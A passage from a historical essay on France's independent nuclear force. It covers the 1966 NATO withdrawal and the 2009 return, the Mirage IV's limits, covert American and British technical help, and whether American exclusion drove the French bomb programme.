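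France also had no seat in the Nuclear Planning Group, although it had complained the loudest about having no say in nuclear plans. NATO set up the group at the end of 1966, in place of the Multilateral Force, so that allies could discuss how the alliance might use nuclear weapons. The group gave West Germany and others a regular hearing, but it gave nobody a veto over American weapons, so it offered far less than de Gaulle had asked for in 1958.

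De Gaulle failed to change NATO for its other members. Vaïsse finds that France's withdrawal strengthened the alliance, because the Americans no longer had to overcome French opposition. NATO formally adopted flexible response in 1967. However, the other fourteen members lost strategic depth, since they could no longer count on French ports, airfields and supply lines in a war.

France and its allies kept up some military cooperation. In December 1966 France and West Germany agreed that about 60,000 French troops would stay in West Germany. France let NATO aircraft cross its territory under annual permits and kept open the military pipeline that carried oil from the Atlantic coast towards Germany. It also remained in NATO's new air-defence radar network, which ran from Norway to Turkey. According to NATO, France needed the network's warnings to complement its nuclear force. Without them,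 France's independent deterrent could hardly have got its bombers off the ground before Soviet missiles arrived.

The most important arrangement was the agreement of 22 August 1967 between General Charles Ailleret, the head of the French armed forces, and General Lyman Lemnitzer, NATO's commander in Europe. In a war, French forces in Germany could come under the operational control of NATO's commander for Central Europe, but only with the French president's consent. Operational control is narrower than command. The NATO general could direct the troops in an agreed mission, but they stayed in a French chain of command. The two generals also agreed on nuclear support for the French forces, which presumably meant that American warheads might be used to defend French troops who could no longer fire them. In July 1974 the Valentin–Ferber agreement extended the planning from one French corps to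 the whole First Army.

So the Americans could plan for French help but not count on it. This mattered considerably in peacetime, because Johnson was right that a defence works better when everyone knows who will be where. But if West Germany were invaded, it is hard to imagine a French president holding back for long with 60,000 of his soldiers in the invaders' path.

### The return in 2009

The withdrawal was controversial in France. In April 1966 Guy Mollet defended a motion of censure against the government over it, but the government survived. François Mitterrand, who voted for the motion, called the decision "voluntary isolation". After he became president in 1981, he worked closely with NATO but did not rejoin the command, and France stayed out of it until 2009.

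Nicolas Sarkozy announced France's return to NATO's integrated military command in June 2008, and it took effect at the alliance's sixtieth-anniversary summit in April 2009. The Soviet Union had collapsed years earlier, and French forces had been working with NATO in crises since the 1990s. Sarkozy also hoped to build a common European defence, which most of France's partners would accept only as a complement to NATO. France did not join the Nuclear Planning Group, and its nuclear force stayed entirely under national control. France could probably have had the same arrangement in 1966 if the bomb had been de Gaulle's only concern.

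## How independent was the French force in practice?

From October 1964, when its first bombers went on alert, France could order a nuclear attack without asking anyone. It is less certain that France could have carried one out without foreign help. Its engineers also received more help than the government admitted. Independence can mean the power to decide, the means to attack, or the ability to design and build the weapons. The nuclear analyst Emmanuelle Maitre named the same three to French deputies in April 2026, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission de la défense nationale et des forces armées* (2026).

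### The power to decide

De Gaulle officially founded the strategic air forces by a decree of 14 January 1964 (Wodka-Gallien, *Pérennité des forces aériennes stratégiques françaises*). Only the president could order them to attack, and no ally had a veto. Unlike Britain, France never placed its bombers or submarines under an allied commander.

French leaders did not expect to fight alone. *Unfit for purpose* (Pelopidas and Philippe, 2021) quotes a letter of May 1962 in which Hervé Alphand, the ambassador in Washington, wrote that the force was mostly meant to trigger the American one "without the Americans being consulted". A year later de Gaulle wrote that a French attack on Russia might bring in the United States, whose weapons he considered the only really effective defence of continental Europe. He also described the French force as "the starter" to Peyrefitte, his information minister.

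Pelopidas and Philippe call France's nuclear posture "catalytic" because its small force would set off the much larger American one. The plan relied on the American arsenal, but it also required complete French freedom to decide whether to attack, because France could not have drawn the United States in with an attack that Washington was able to stop.

The president's control over his own crews was less complete. While de Gaulle was in office, a display error during a drill at Orange, in southern France, made a Mirage IV crew believe its mission was real. The crew took off with a nuclear bomb and, as the procedure required, ignored repeated attempts to recall it. It turned back only after finding no tanker at the refuelling point. De Gaulle's chief of staff did not tell him about the incident.

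### The means to attack

Pelopidas and Philippe conclude that the force was neither independent nor a credible deterrent "until 1974 at the earliest". They used French, British, American and Soviet records, interviews with people who had worked on the programme, and their own calculations of what the Mirage IV could do.

Critics' best evidence against independence is a French air staff note of April 1959. The staff assumed that France would attack together with the United States and Britain and would be responsible for two of twenty Soviet cities, which would take about 40 bombers. Attacking alone would have taken at least 316, which the staff dismissed as unrealistic. France eventually had 36 aircraft in its front-line squadrons, roughly what its planners wanted for a small part in an allied attack. It told the public that this force could deter the Soviet Union by itself.

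Even the figure of 40 was based on a better bomber than the one France chose. In the spring of 1959 Dassault was working on a version twice the size of the prototype, which might have needed American engines. Pierre Guillaumat, by then the armed forces minister, cancelled it that August because of the cost and the engine problem, and chose the smaller Mirage IVA. The air force then had to find tankers to refuel it. One general told his attachés in London and Washington that tankers with serious shortcomings would do, because the Mirages would refuel on a real mission only when France had no choice but to use "the weapon of despair".

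In July 1962 the French armed forces minister, Pierre Messmer, asked Robert McNamara for aerial tankers, and the United States sold France twelve Boeing KC-135s. The United States could have refused, as it did with some navigation equipment. After the sale, however, French crews flew the tankers, and no American could call them back during a mission. The United States could presumably have made them hard to maintain by withholding spare parts. France therefore relied on American goodwill over the long term, but it could launch an attack without American permission.

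The tankers also helped less than France had hoped. Refuelling added only about 300 miles to the bomber's range, according to British intelligence. The northern route from Cambrai to Moscow, over Denmark and Finland, was about 1,650 miles, so a bomber still had about 1,350 miles to fly after refuelling. Pelopidas and Philippe calculate that its 15,000 litres of fuel would last about 860 miles if it flew half the distance at supersonic speed. Even at the lowest consumption they give, 12 litres a mile, the fuel would run out after 1,250 miles.

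Patterson thought a French bomber with extra fuel tanks could just reach Moscow on a one-way flight, and a French air staff map of May 1961 showed a one-way flight there. The bomber's range depended partly on how it was loaded and flown. In 1965 the air force switched to low-level attacks to avoid Soviet missiles, which halved the range. A bomber that flew low for most of the way could hardly have reached Moscow on any of these estimates, but it could probably still have reached closer cities on the French target list, such as Riga and Kaliningrad.

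De Gaulle had told his ministers that France needed to be able to kill a quarter or a half of the Russian population, or as many Russians as there were French people. This meant between 30 and 60 million deaths. Pelopidas and Philippe estimate that one French bomb would have killed between 40,000 and 130,000 people in a large Soviet city. If all 36 front-line aircraft had each reached a different city, they would have killed fewer than five million people.

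The French bombers would not have attacked all at once. The air force had planned to keep twelve in the air at all times, but it had nine ready to take off, one at each airfield. The other 27 would have followed in three groups over about eighteen hours. Crews also had to cool the first bomb they carried, the AN11, with liquid ammonia because heat from its plutonium could crack the explosives around it.

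From 1971, France placed its land-based missiles in silos on the Plateau d'Albion in Provence. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee reported in 1972 that a Soviet surprise attack would very probably destroy all 18 silos, and that the bombers had very poor prospects even if already dispersed. France had no system to warn of incoming missiles. The committee thought the force could be useful only if France struck first, a scenario it found "virtually impossible to visualise".

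Submarines solved this problem, but not as soon as the French government suggests. The Ministère des Armées' *La dissuasion nucléaire française*, a 2026 brochure, describes the submarine force as continuously ready for action since 1972. France had only one missile submarine on patrol that year, and one submarine cannot stay at sea permanently. Pelopidas and Philippe choose 1974 because the third submarine entered service then. But they also cite an interview according to which France had an average of 1.9 submarines available from July 1974 to August 1976, fewer than the two it needed to guarantee that one was always on patrol. By their own test, the second half of 1976 may be a better date.

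### Is the verdict too harsh?

Other historians have judged the force more favourably. In a standard history of French defence, Jean Doise and Maurice Vaïsse call it "a reality in 1969", though one that had only just become operational. Christian Malis, Gallois's biographer, writes that the Mirage IV could reach most of its targets and return. As Kennedy's adviser in 1962, McGeorge Bundy thought the French force could only be a danger to everyone, including the French, but in 1988 he called it a remarkable achievement and said it was comparable to Britain's by 1969.

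Vaïsse and another historian, Dominique Mongin, responded to the 2021 article in the journal that published it. Pelopidas and Philippe (2023) answered them in *Response to the article ‘Unfit for purpose’*.

Malis's claim is the hardest to defend, since French officers planned for one-way flights. The dispute over 1969 is mostly about how much a force must do to count as a deterrent. Gallois thought some chance of retaliation was enough, and de Gaulle was confident that some of the bombers would get through. Pelopidas and Philippe reply that even Gallois required the force to survive a first strike, and that nobody who mattered believed it would. They report that Soviet officials saw the French force mainly as leverage in France's quarrels with its allies, and they found no evidence that the Mirage IV influenced Soviet air defences.

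There is a strong case that the early French force was weak, but a less convincing one that it was dependent. A short-range bomber with an unreliable bomb can still be entirely under national control. French crews would have flown French bombers, carrying French bombs, on French orders. They would have needed American-built tankers for the longer missions, and they might well have failed.

### Foreign parts

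France made its own plutonium and designed its own bombs, but the Mirage IV bomber contained a good deal of foreign equipment. A British company supplied the radar that measured its speed and drift, an American company supplied its long-range radios, and the United States helped pay for a device to confuse enemy radar. The guidance system of the silo-based missiles drew on American patents and know-how. It could aim them only within 60 degrees of a fixed direction, towards the Soviet Union, although de Gaulle had said that France should be able to strike anywhere on earth.

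French officials had not originally planned to do without American help. Guillaumat kept seeking it for a missile based on Polaris until January 1960, when he said it was time to realise there would be none.

### The British hint of 1967

A foreigner also helped France develop the hydrogen bomb it tested in August 1968. Billaud and Journé's account is valuable because Pierre Billaud was one of the CEA scientists working on the bomb. By early 1967 the scientists had studied several designs without agreeing on one. That April Michel Carayol, a CEA engineer, proposed using the X-rays from an atomic explosion to compress the fusion fuel before it ignites. Modern hydrogen bombs use this principle, but his colleagues did not adopt it immediately.

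In September William Cook, who had directed much of Britain's hydrogen bomb work in the 1950s, spoke to the French military attaché in London. His remarks were enough for the CEA to recognise that Carayol had found the right approach, though he did not hand over a design. The scientists concentrated on that approach and tested the bomb eleven months later.

Cook's reasons are unclear. Britain had reapplied to join the Common Market that May, and its government may have hoped to please de Gaulle, who rejected the application anyway in November. Cook may not have broken Britain's promises to Washington, since Britain had tested its own hydrogen bomb before it had access to American designs.

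The French already had the idea and would probably have tested it eventually, but the hint saved them perhaps a year or more of work on the alternatives. The CEA could use the hint quickly because its scientists had done the groundwork, without which they would have learned very little from the conversation.

### Why Nixon reversed American policy

When Nixon, who admired de Gaulle, took office in January 1969, the 1964 directive was still in force. But France had tested a hydrogen bomb, and refusing help could no longer stop it from becoming a nuclear power. According to the Wilson Center, Nixon and Henry Kissinger thought a more effective French force would strengthen the American position against the Soviet Union.

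In WMD Junction's *US-French Nuclear Cooperation*, the French analyst Bruno Tertrais writes that by helping France, the United States would learn more about the French force and keep France firmly on the Western side.

The French made the first detailed request at the end of 1969, when their armaments ministry asked the Pentagon for advice on missile reliability, navigation by the stars, and re-entry vehicles, the shells that protect warheads as they fall back through the atmosphere. De Gaulle had resigned that April. His successor, Georges Pompidou, visited Washington in February 1970 and admitted to Nixon that French missiles might not reach their targets. Within weeks, Nixon decided that the Americans should be "forthcoming".

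Some of Nixon's officials opposed helping France. Gerard Smith, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wrote to Kissinger "please don't", because help for France could damage arms talks with Moscow and relations with West Germany. The US government took another year to agree on terms. In March 1971 Nixon approved what officials called "minimal aid", which allowed Americans to help France improve its existing missiles but not develop new ones.

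Under the procedure the two sides agreed on that June, the French sent summaries of their technical problems, which ranged from rocket propulsion to electrical connectors. The Americans replied with advice, and experts from both countries then met to discuss it. The French took the American team to Bordeaux to see the missiles and the factory.

Both governments kept the American help secret. Disclosure would have forced Nixon to explain to other allies why they could not have the same help, and French presidents to explain why an independent force needed it. The American political scientist Richard Ullman revealed the programme in 1989, after interviewing more than a hundred former officials. Documents released later confirmed most of his account but dated the decision to 1970, three years earlier than his sources had.

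### How "negative guidance" worked

The US Atomic Energy Act still prevented American officials from giving France weapon designs. The two governments looked for a way around it in the summer of 1973, when Robert Galley, the French defence minister, made two secret visits to the United States. He wanted help with a new warhead's trigger, the small atomic bomb that sets off a hydrogen bomb. A lighter trigger would let a missile carry more warheads.

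Under "negative guidance", French scientists would describe what they were doing or considering, and the Americans could respond, as Kissinger told Galley, "That's the wrong way". Kissinger believed this did not need Congress's consent because nobody would be handing over a design. Galley agreed that Congress did not have to approve a choice between two kinds of trigger.

The legal argument was weak, because an expert who rules out one of a designer's two options has in effect told him which to build. The method also resembled what Cook had done in London six years earlier, and it had the same limit, since an American could only correct ideas that the French already had.

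It is uncertain how much of this guidance France received. In August 1975 President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing asked Ford and Kissinger for more of it, saying it would help "if you could tell more to our people negatively". By late 1975 the White House had still not approved such guidance for the trigger, and Kissinger's aide Helmut Sonnenfeldt told French officials that the Atomic Energy Act was an obstacle. Ullman's sources said that France did get such guidance and that the cooperation was probably closest under Jimmy Carter, who became president in 1977. But they admitted that nobody really knew what American scientists told their French colleagues over lunch.

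### What France received

The record is clearer for other kinds of help. The Wilson Center's collection of American documents shows what France asked for up to 1975 and how Washington answered.

| French request | American answer |
|---|---|
| Better reliability for existing missiles | Advice from 1971 |
| Navigation by the stars | Refused in 1970, because it could make missiles accurate enough to hit Soviet forces |
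| Weapon safety | Talks from June 1972, including the principles of locks against unauthorised use |
| Protection of missiles and warheads against nuclear explosions | Approved in March 1973 and extended in June 1975 |
| Intelligence on Soviet missile defences | Approved in March 1973 |
| Several warheads on one missile | Some information from June 1975, but not on aiming them separately |
| Underground testing | Technical help from 1975, but no use of the Nevada test site |

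In 1974 American intelligence also gave French planners the locations of all the Soviet anti-aircraft missile sites, according to Pelopidas and Philippe. The French had been planning bomber routes for ten years without that information, and had wrongly assumed that Sebastopol had no such missiles.

French officials said the missile advice saved them "time and money". American views of the French programme varied widely. John Foster, the Pentagon's research chief, called it the "worst nuclear program in the world", while Ullman's sources thought it highly sophisticated. Foster had seen the French requests, which naturally focused on what was going wrong.

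Tertrais argues in WMD Junction that, as far as is publicly known, the United States never supplied a warhead design or anything else that France could not have developed itself. He considers France more independent than Britain ever was in technology, industry and operations. This seems right, since Britain bought its submarine missiles from the United States while France built its own. American advice made France's later weapons better and cheaper, but by the time it began in 1971, France had already tested a hydrogen bomb and built its bombers and first missiles.

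### What Washington wanted in return

At first Nixon asked for nothing specific in return for helping France. Kissinger told him the help was a political gesture and did not involve a major change in nuclear policy. By September 1973 Kissinger wanted more, and according to the Wilson Center he said that the "real quid pro quo is the basic orientation of French policy".

Kissinger worried that the European Community, which Britain had joined that January, might become a bloc opposed to the United States. He hoped that nuclear help would draw France away from its partners and create rivalry with Britain. He wanted the French to believe they could get ahead of the British, though he intended only to "keep them even". He planned to make Galley "drool" with "tid-bits" but give him little for some time.

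The plan did not work very well. When war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours in October 1973, France and other European countries refused to follow American policy. The Americans warned Galley that French policy was removing the political basis for cooperation. They did not act on his new requests until 1975, though the help they had already approved continued. Pompidou complained bitterly that they had broken their word, but he did not change his policy.

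Kissinger could delay French projects but not stop them, so he had little to threaten France with. If France had bought its missiles from the United States, as Britain did, the same quarrel would have been much more dangerous for France.

### The Ottawa declaration

NATO's foreign ministers met in Ottawa on 19 June 1974, while the new requests were still on hold. Their declaration stated that the British and French nuclear forces could play "a deterrent role of their own" and added to the alliance's overall deterrence. The United States signed it twelve years after McNamara had criticized small national nuclear forces in his speech at Ann Arbor.

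France gave up nothing in return for the declaration, neither rejoining the integrated command nor accepting NATO targets. The declaration gave France some of the recognition it had sought since 1958, but no share in American decisions. It is weak evidence that the force worked, because Britain signed it only two years after British intelligence had found most of the force vulnerable.

Cooperation continued and became more equal. According to Tertrais, a 1985 bilateral agreement widened the exchanges and brought them into line with American law, and the two governments updated it in 1996 as they prepared to give up nuclear testing.

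### The force in 2026

France removed its land-based missiles in the 1990s and now has four missile submarines and a force of Rafale fighters with nuclear cruise missiles. *French nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimated that France had about 290 warheads. At the Île Longue submarine base on 2 March 2026, President Macron announced that he had ordered an increase in warheads and that France would no longer publish the size of its arsenal (*Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion*, 2026). CSIS's *Macron's Île-Longue Speech* describes the increase as the first since 1992.

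Macron gave neither a number nor a date. *La dissuasion nucléaire française à l’épreuve d’un nouvel ordre européen* (Fayet, 2026) reports that the armed forces minister later spoke of producing the new warheads by about 2030.

France can make its own nuclear warheads, but it has dismantled the plants that produced plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons, so the new warheads will reuse material from old ones. France also needs tritium, a radioactive gas that must be replenished because half of it decays every twelve years. A civilian power station at Civaux now helps to produce it.

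The means of attack are also more European than in 1964, as Airbus tankers now refuel the Rafales in place of American KC-135s. The main gap, which British intelligence noticed in 1972, is that France still has no adequate missile warning system of its own. It started a project with Germany in 2025 to build one, but Fayet does not expect results soon. The gap matters less than it did, because a submarine at sea can survive a surprise attack without warning.

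Macron also announced "forward deterrence". Britain, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Greece, Sweden and Denmark have agreed to join talks. Partners may take part in French nuclear exercises, support French nuclear operations with conventional forces, and temporarily host parts of the French strategic air force. France would benefit too, because aircraft scattered across Europe would be harder to destroy.

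Fayet writes that a Rafale might take a nuclear weapon to an ally's base in a crisis, but that France does not plan to store any there. This corrects reports in several newspapers that France was going to station nuclear weapons abroad.

Macron ruled out sharing the final decision, the planning or the execution. France alone will define its vital interests, and he said its partners will not have a guarantee in the strict sense. Chatham House's *Macron’s nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026) calls the policy Gaullist, which accurately describes the control France keeps. But the offer to partners resembles the consultation without a veto that de Gaulle found insufficient in 1959. Similarly, the strategist Olivier Zajec told the Assemblée nationale's defence committee that the German debate now includes fears of depending on Paris.

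## Would France have built the bomb if it had been let in?

France would almost certainly have built a bomb even if the United States had treated it like Britain. From 1958, the United States helped Britain make nuclear weapons. The same help would have made a French bomb cheaper and better, but would hardly have made French leaders want one less.

It is harder to say how much else the American refusal explains. People who blame it for the *force de frappe* often combine three claims: that exclusion led France to decide on a bomb, shaped the weapons France built, and caused the political break with Washington. The evidence for each claim is quite different.

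### Did exclusion lead France to decide on a bomb?

France's bomb programme began before Congress changed the law in Britain's favour in July 1958, so Washington's preference for Britain is unlikely to be why France built the bomb. In April 1958, Gaillard ordered preparations for a nuclear test, and France had made other commitments even earlier. According to *Unfit for purpose*, it signed the contract for the first Mirage IV prototype in April 1957.

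The secrecy of the McMahon Act is a better candidate because it began in 1946. But it only denied France the means of making a bomb, which matters only to a country that already wants one. In September 1954, members of the Defence Committee were worried about France's place in an alliance that planned to fight with nuclear weapons France did not control. American bomb designs would have relieved that worry only by helping France build a bomb.

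The best evidence that exclusion mattered comes from November 1957, when Gaillard's ministers talked of making nuclear weapons with West Germany and Italy if the Americans and British went on discriminating against their other allies. Some of those involved would have been content with American weapons, so a generous offer of weapons that winter might have divided the government and delayed the test. It probably would not have ended the programme, since Marcoule's first reactor was already running and the CEA's officials had kept the work going under ministers who were more doubtful about it.

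The 1958 amendment may even have given France a new reason to test, because an ally had to build its own weapons before it could qualify for help with them. But the amendment cannot have had much influence on France's first test, because France had set the date before it passed.

### Why did French leaders want one?

The usual explanation for the French bomb is security. Soviet troops were stationed in East Germany, and once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, the French had reason to doubt the American guarantee. In 1959 de Gaulle asked Eisenhower whether future presidents would risk American cities to keep Berlin, Brussels and Paris free. Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, quotes this question as central to the security explanation, then argues against that explanation.

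His best argument compares France with West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland, which also had reason to fear the Soviet Union. He considers all of them capable of building a bomb at the time, but none did. He also borrows a point from Lawrence Scheinman's 1965 book on the Fourth Republic's atomic policy. Britain had nuclear weapons during the Suez crisis and had to withdraw anyway, so it is unclear why Suez should have convinced the French that a bomb would have helped them.

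In July 1959, when the CEA was about to deliver the bomb, Francis Perrin, its high commissioner and one of its two heads, used the same example in a top-secret note to de Gaulle. He warned that a few bombs could create "a dangerous illusion of force and independence", and that using them in a major war would amount to national suicide.

These arguments weaken the security explanation but do not refute it. Governments can draw the wrong lesson from a crisis, and Mollet's ministers acted after Suez as if a bomb would have helped. Some of the other countries Sagan cites also went part of the way toward a bomb. In the CEA and Fondation Charles de Gaulle volume, Camille Grand, a former NATO official, recalls Swedish experts telling him how far ahead of France they had been in 1958–59. In *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, a reply to Sagan, Farago (2025) compares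 several countries and concludes that domestic politics and norms play a significant part, but that security concerns underlie both.

For France, Sagan prefers an explanation based on norms, meaning shared beliefs about what a proper modern state should have. On this view, governments acquire nuclear weapons for some of the same reasons they set up national airlines and send teams to the Olympics. France ended the Second World War on the winning side but with much less power than it was used to. The stated purpose of its first five-year atomic plan was to ensure that it would "still be an important country" in ten years.

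De Gaulle often talked this way. Wilfrid Kohl, whose 1971 book Sagan draws on, writes that when a strategist sent de Gaulle a study of French nuclear doctrine, de Gaulle thanked him but replied that the only important question was whether France would remain France. The desire for rank would also explain the doctrine France adopted in 1967, that its weapons should be able to strike in every direction, although the only likely attacker lay to the east. Soutou insists in the CEA and Fondation Charles de Gaulle volume that this was a serious commitment, backed by weapons plans, which France dropped because of the crisis of 1968.

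Rank can explain almost any decision to build the bomb, because any government can hope that a weapon will raise its standing. Italian leaders cared about standing too. Hymans (2009), in *The struggle over the bomb in the French Fourth Republic*, narrows the explanation to individual leaders. In *Leaders’ national identity conceptions and nuclear choices*, an earlier chapter of the same book, he argues that the consequences of going nuclear are too uncertain to calculate, so leaders fall back on their idea of the nation. In his account, leaders tend to want the bomb if they see their country as naturally opposed to its main rival and naturally at least its rival's equal.

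For the French, the rival was Germany, and Hymans puts Mendès France and de Gaulle among the nationalists who thought France could match it. The "Europeans" who dominated the Fourth Republic also saw Germany as an opponent but did not think France was its equal, and several times they nearly signed away France's right to a bomb. This explains well the plutonium limit in the European Defence Community treaty and the early versions of Euratom. It fits less well with Mollet, who was as much a "European" as anyone and still approved atomic explosions after Suez, or with Gaillard, who set a date for the test while his government was asking the Germans to help pay for enriched uranium.

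In his book, Scheinman gave much of the credit to a small group of administrators, officers and politicians around the CEA. In *Unfit for purpose*, Pelopidas and Philippe use records that Scheinman could not see to describe a similar group, which they write "needed a leader to act behind". They quote a former air force chief of staff as saying that France had no concept of nuclear defence when it ordered the Mirage IV prototype. In November 1961, with 50 bombers under contract, General André Puget, the chairman of the joint chiefs, told Debré that none of the chiefs of staff had produced a useful study of which weapons the force needed. De Gaulle's officials misled him, or failed to inform him, about the bomber's performance and about the need for enriched uranium as well as plutonium.

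Larrauri (2014) follows the historian Gabrielle Hecht in treating the bomb, like the civilian reactors, as part of a reconstruction of France led by technocrats. The influence of officials explains why the programme survived so many changes of government, but not why prime ministers kept approving it. France acquired weapons before working out a strategy, but other nuclear powers have done the same, so this does not prove that nobody had a reason for wanting them.

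Vaïsse (1992), in *Le choix atomique de la France (1945-1958)*, concludes that competition among allies mattered more than the threat from the enemy. This is probably the most convincing explanation, because it fits the dates. Britain tested its bomb in 1952. In 1954, the year of Mendès France's meeting, NATO turned to nuclear weapons and the allies agreed to let West Germany rearm. Soutou adds that French leaders were still obsessed with the defeat of 1940, and that the fights over the two European treaties taught them to equate nuclear weapons with national independence. He has since made this claim more cautiously, and credits de Gaulle with making the connection absolute.

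Exclusion also played a modest part because allies compete for status. By helping Britain and not France, the United States publicly ranked France lower, which hurt even when France could manage without the help.

The newest general history, *Histoire de la dissuasion nucléaire française* (2026), by Florian Galleri, Benoît Grémare and Pincé, makes it harder to attribute the programme to de Gaulle's pride or his rebuffs in Washington. In their interview with Diploweb, Pincé credits the Fourth Republic with most of the early work. Galleri says French deterrence policy has changed with governments, budgets and criticism, contrary to the common idea that it has always been the same. If he is right, no single motive is likely to explain French policy in both 1954 and 1966.

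### Did exclusion shape what France built?

There is much stronger evidence that exclusion affected how France built its nuclear force. France had to build Pierrelatte because the United States would not sell it uranium for weapons, and it had to work out for itself how to make a hydrogen bomb. Exclusion may also have affected the order in which it built its forces. *Unfit for purpose* cites the historian Claude Carlier, who writes that France chose bombers in 1956 because it had no experience with long-range missiles.

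Even with American help, France would still have had plutonium bombs and the Mirage IV. But exclusion explains much of why the force was late, expensive and, for some years, of rather poor quality. It also explains why France developed industries that could make warheads, missiles and submarine reactors, when Britain had stopped making some of these itself.

### Did exclusion cause the break with Washington?

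The American refusal certainly made relations worse. Soutou calls it a major cause of irritation and thinks it contributed to France's rejection of the 1963 test ban treaty and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which was meant to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. But he says the main reason was the needs of the French programme, which still had to test in the atmosphere. De Gaulle also objected on principle to a treaty that gave nuclear powers rights it denied to everyone else.

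De Gaulle did resent the secrecy. Vernon Walters, who interpreted for Eisenhower, remembered de Gaulle asking why the Americans would not tell him what a thousand Soviet corporals already knew. In May 1962, about three weeks after Kennedy decided to keep the ban on nuclear help, de Gaulle said that France's nuclear force was aimed at "abusive protectors" as well as adversaries. He may not have known about Kennedy's decision, though, and he had been complaining about American control since 1958.

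The timing of the break is the best argument against exclusion as its main cause. In the CEA and Fondation Charles de Gaulle volume, Soutou dates it to 1963, and the historian Frédéric Gloriant describes de Gaulle's press conference that January as the start of a schism. Kennedy had offered France missiles less than four weeks earlier. If being shut out had been the main grievance, relations should have improved after this limited offer. De Gaulle objected to its conditions, and when he withdrew France from NATO's integrated command three years later, he complained about foreign control of French forces and territory, not about being denied American secrets.

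### What if France had received Britain's terms in 1958?

Congress would have had to drop the "substantial progress" rule or accept that France met it. If it had done either that July, de Gaulle would probably have taken the help. He had told Dulles that it would save money, and he later said in public that France could buy its weapons, provided they belonged to France. He told Eisenhower in 1959 that he "was not asking for anything", but this was probably pride, because his officials kept asking for missiles and uranium.

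The first test would have taken place at about the same time, since Marcoule was already making the plutonium for it. But with American designs and uranium, France could probably have had a hydrogen bomb several years before 1968, and it might have postponed the plant at Pierrelatte or built a smaller one.

Parliament would have been easier to persuade too. In 1960 Mollet objected mainly to a purely national force, and the senators objected to the cost. A programme with American help would have been cheaper and looked less like a rejection of the alliance. Some deputies who signed the censure motions might have voted for such a programme.

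De Gaulle would have found the terms harder to accept. According to Gloriant, after 1958 the British let their bombers become part of American war planning and targeting, exchanged plutonium for American uranium, and in 1960 gave up their own missile, Blue Streak, expecting to buy Skybolt. De Gaulle could have accepted an exchange of materials. Joint planning was close to what he asked for in September 1958, but he also wanted a veto, which the British did not have.

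The main danger to France's independence would have been giving up its own missile, which might have happened gradually. If a good American missile had been for sale, any finance minister would have asked why France was paying to develop a worse one. De Gaulle would have resisted, but he left office in 1969, and his successors might not have. If American help had changed French policy, it would probably have done so by leaving France with fewer alternatives, not through gratitude.

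France would probably still have quarrelled with NATO. De Gaulle withdrew the Mediterranean fleet from NATO command in 1959 largely because of Algeria, and he kept American warheads out of France because he did not control them. But if the *force de frappe* had depended on American uranium and spare parts in 1966, he would have had much more to lose by expelling American forces, and might have settled for less than a complete withdrawal from the command.

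### What if Kennedy had offered Polaris with warheads in 1962?

By December 1962 France had committed much more money. It had signed contracts for 50 Mirage IVs and was building Pierrelatte, so the bombers would have gone on alert in 1964 whatever Kennedy offered. Even a complete offer, with help on hydrogen warheads and submarines as well as missiles, could have affected only the later part of the force.

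Historians have long argued over whether de Gaulle missed an opportunity at Nassau. Gloriant, who has studied the British side of the negotiations, thinks Macmillan and de Gaulle wanted different things. Macmillan told Kennedy that independence and interdependence were two sides of the same coin, and he bargained over how much of each Britain would get, while de Gaulle treated independence as a principle. Gloriant concludes that Macmillan obtained more than de Gaulle would admit, but much less than de Gaulle could have accepted. Soutou is a little less sure, saying Paris saw the offer as submission to the Americans and British, when their intentions may have been less clear-cut.

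Whether de Gaulle would have accepted a better offer depends on its conditions. If Kennedy had added warheads but still required France to assign its submarines to NATO, de Gaulle would very likely have refused, because foreign command was one of his main objections on 14 January. He would have lost his practical objection, that France had no warheads or submarines for Polaris, and would have had to rely on his political ones.

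An offer with no conditions would have been much harder to turn down. That autumn, shortly before Nassau, the French had approached British and American firms for a heat exchanger, an essential part of a nuclear submarine's propulsion. The Americans at first agreed to sell it, but the sale fell through. Since France was willing to buy such a part abroad, de Gaulle might well have accepted warhead designs on the same basis, and perhaps some missiles, while keeping a French missile programme in case the supply stopped. He would then have got his submarines earlier without giving up much.

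Nobody in France could have forced de Gaulle to act against his wishes. In the autumn of 1962 he won a referendum on electing the president by popular vote, and his supporters then won the parliamentary elections. The war in Algeria was over, so he no longer needed the deputies who had tolerated the *force de frappe* for the sake of peace there.

Kennedy was in a weaker position. He could not share warhead designs without congressional approval, and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had not yet approved even the sale of an attack submarine. He also wanted French weapons tied to NATO, so he had little reason to make the unconditional offer that de Gaulle was most likely to accept.

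### Britain, West Germany and Italy

The McMahon Act cut Britain off in 1946, and Britain, like France, went on to build its own bomb, which it had by 1952. But when the Americans offered to resume cooperation, the British accepted, and two years later they had given up their own long-range missile. Being shut out had given them a reason to build a bomb, but it had not made them want to do without American help permanently.

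The British came close to changing course at Nassau. On the evening of 19 December Peter Thorneycroft, the British defence minister, wanted to break off the talks, and Macmillan hinted that Britain might side with de Gaulle. According to Gloriant, Kennedy later felt that he had narrowly avoided a disaster, because the British might have made a nuclear agreement with France. Macmillan and de Gaulle had discussed cooperation at every meeting since 1958. But by then the British had received American designs that they could not pass on, so the 1958 agreement also kept France from getting much of what Britain could have offered. In the heat exchanger affair, the British held back out of loyalty to Washington, and the Americans went ahead without telling them.

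West Germany had fewer rights than France and did not build a bomb, though some of its leaders wanted one. In 1962 Franz Josef Strauss, still defence minister, went to Paris and asked Pierre Messmer, his French counterpart, for help in getting nuclear weapons, and offered cooperation on other arms in return. German engineers worked on uranium enrichment during the 1960s. In 1968 West Germany argued that the Non-Proliferation Treaty should last only 25 years, and then took seven years to ratify it, according to Grand's account in the CEA and Fondation Charles de Gaulle volume.

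But West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons, and it relied on American troops to defend it against a Soviet army on its border. Breaking the promise would have alarmed its allies as well as Moscow. De Gaulle understood this, and told Macmillan in 1961 that the Germans were a people with a broken back. He was more patient with their reliance on Washington than with Britain's because he thought the British had a choice.

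The 1947 peace treaty had forbidden Italy to have atomic weapons, but Italy and the Western powers had treated the treaty's military clauses as lapsed since the early 1950s. In 1957 Italy agreed to work on nuclear weapons with France and West Germany. When de Gaulle ended that project, Italy did not start one of its own. It had no equivalent of Marcoule, and its government may not have been able to afford even a share in the French enrichment plant.

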